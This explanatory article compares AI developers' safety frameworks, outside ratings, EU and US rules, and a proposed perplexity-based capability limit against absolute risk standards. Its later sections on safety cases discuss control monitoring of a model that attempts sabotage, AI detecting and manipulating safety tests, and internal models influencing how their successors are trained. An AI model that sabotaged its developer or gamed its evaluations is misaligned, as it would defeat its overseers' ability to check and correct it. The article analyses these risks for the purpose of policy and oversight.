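The word "low" is also too vague to compare with a regulator's limit, because Anthropic's policy does not attach a probability to it. Many people would call a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe low. But if that were the chance of everyone dying within six months, it would be 20 times what Britain's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year allows over that period. A model could therefore be correctly rated "low" and still fail an absolute standard. "Low" could also mean one in a billion, which would pass almost any standard.

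### Outside assessments

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary commitment). The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they oversee the whole process, with the four areas weighted equally.

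The median company scored 18 percent overall. Most companies scored below 10 percent on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company says it will accept. Meta scored highest on this measure, at 22 percent, mainly because it described the catastrophes it wanted to prevent. No company had a documented process for choosing its risk tolerance, and almost none had sought outside advice or public input.

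The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, covers a wider range of evidence, including companies' research, testing and treatment of whistleblowers. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. An earlier edition came out in December 2025. The table gives results for the five American companies that appear in both studies.

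| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Risk tolerance score, 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Under 10% | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Under 10% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | D | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | D | F | F |

The existential safety grades assess how well a company has prepared to prevent extreme harm from very advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in December 2025. According to Cumming's summary, the reviewers found that no company had a robust strategy for controlling AI smarter than people. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute again gave no company a grade above D+.

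These grades do not independently support the argument that no developer is acceptably safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, made the best-known version of the argument, which sets a limit of one in 100 million. Mistral, which received an F overall, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly for others to modify. The reviewers could also choose how much weight to give each indicator, so a different panel might have given different grades.

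The index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic's published policy confirms this for Anthropic.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. A company could also get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had promised. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The scores measure the quality of a company's commitments, not its chance of avoiding a disaster. A company that stated in detail that it would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction could earn a high mark for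 defining its risk tolerance.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses that risk. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power useful for deciding which models need a closer look, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. They must decide in advance what risk they will accept and leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that people evade. Sometimes companies must also bring in independent assessors.

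The Code therefore requires each company to set its own standard for acceptable risk. The company may express its risk estimates as a range of percentages or with a word such as "moderate". This makes the Code closer to Britain's duty to justify a plant's safety than to the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, which applies whatever the operator thinks is reasonable.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, since a company that says it "may" pause development can hardly violate its framework by continuing.

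Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, describes three proposals as of early December 2026, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
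| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. These bills would give the government the power to refuse, which no company framework gives to an outsider. But the regulator would still have to decide how much risk justifies a refusal, and the FRONTIER Act would give it no binding standard for that decision.

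### A limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

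Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads N words and gives the probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second, and so on, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random from ten words. A better model has a lower perplexity. In practice, models predict fragments of words. An outsider could check a model's perplexity, unlike terms such as "severe harm" or "adequate safeguards".

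Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to manipulate. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long plans without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could still build more dangerous systems.

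Even a perfect measure of ability would provide only a capability threshold. Someone would still have to work out how much risk a model poses at each level of ability and how much safeguards reduce that risk. The proposal is valuable mainly because it would apply to several companies at once. If the leading developers all kept to the same limits, none of them could justify exceeding a limit by saying the others were about to.

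### What passing an absolute standard would take

Before a developer could pass an absolute standard, someone else would have to write one. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so, because the decision involves value judgements about matters such as future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

A regulator that set a numerical limit would also have to say which harms it covers. The US government once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. An AI regulator that set separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would need to make sure that the total risk was acceptable. The limits would also need to cover a long enough period, since a limit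 on harm within 12 months would not cover an attack that took terrorists three years to prepare.

The developer would then have to show that its system met the limit. In other industries, companies often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers can use for AI:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm.
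- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had those abilities.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

The easiest safety argument to make is that a model is unable to do something dangerous, but this argument becomes less convincing as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not yet do the AI research that would have triggered stricter requirements (Anthropic, 2026). But it said that ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

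A control argument would need a great deal of evidence to meet a strict limit. Suppose a model will try to sabotage its developer once a year, and success would be catastrophic. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the developer's monitoring must miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts. If the monitoring catches every attempt in n independent tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n, so it would need around 30,000 tests without a miss. The tests would also have to resemble real attempts. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, in which case even a perfect record could be misleading.

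Developers are furthest from being able to make an alignment argument for superintelligence. In the 2025 study, the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, the lowest for any type of safeguard.

An independent auditor would have to check the safety case. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits of AI systems, the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined what it could examine, and could sometimes stop it from publishing bad results. Researchers have suggested that regulators could assign auditors from an approved list and rotate them, with the auditors paid from a shared fund. Auditors would also need to see more than a model's answers, since tests limited to those answers can miss serious problems.

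Anthropic has adopted some of these protections. Its outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. That is an improvement on 2025, when none of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if the public version of a report on a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research leaves out important information. The reviewers also can't block a model, since the chief executive and the safety officer normally make the final decision.

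The last requirement is that someone outside the company can refuse permission. The FAA can withhold approval from an aircraft no matter how much the manufacturer has spent on it, and the three bills in Congress would create a similar power over AI models. That power would need to cover models that companies use only internally. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. Anthropic's own policy identifies AI companies' internal systems as the most likely near-term source of dangerous sabotage, because they could influence how developers train and test their successors. A law that required approval only before release, as the MONITOR Act would, might never apply to such a model.
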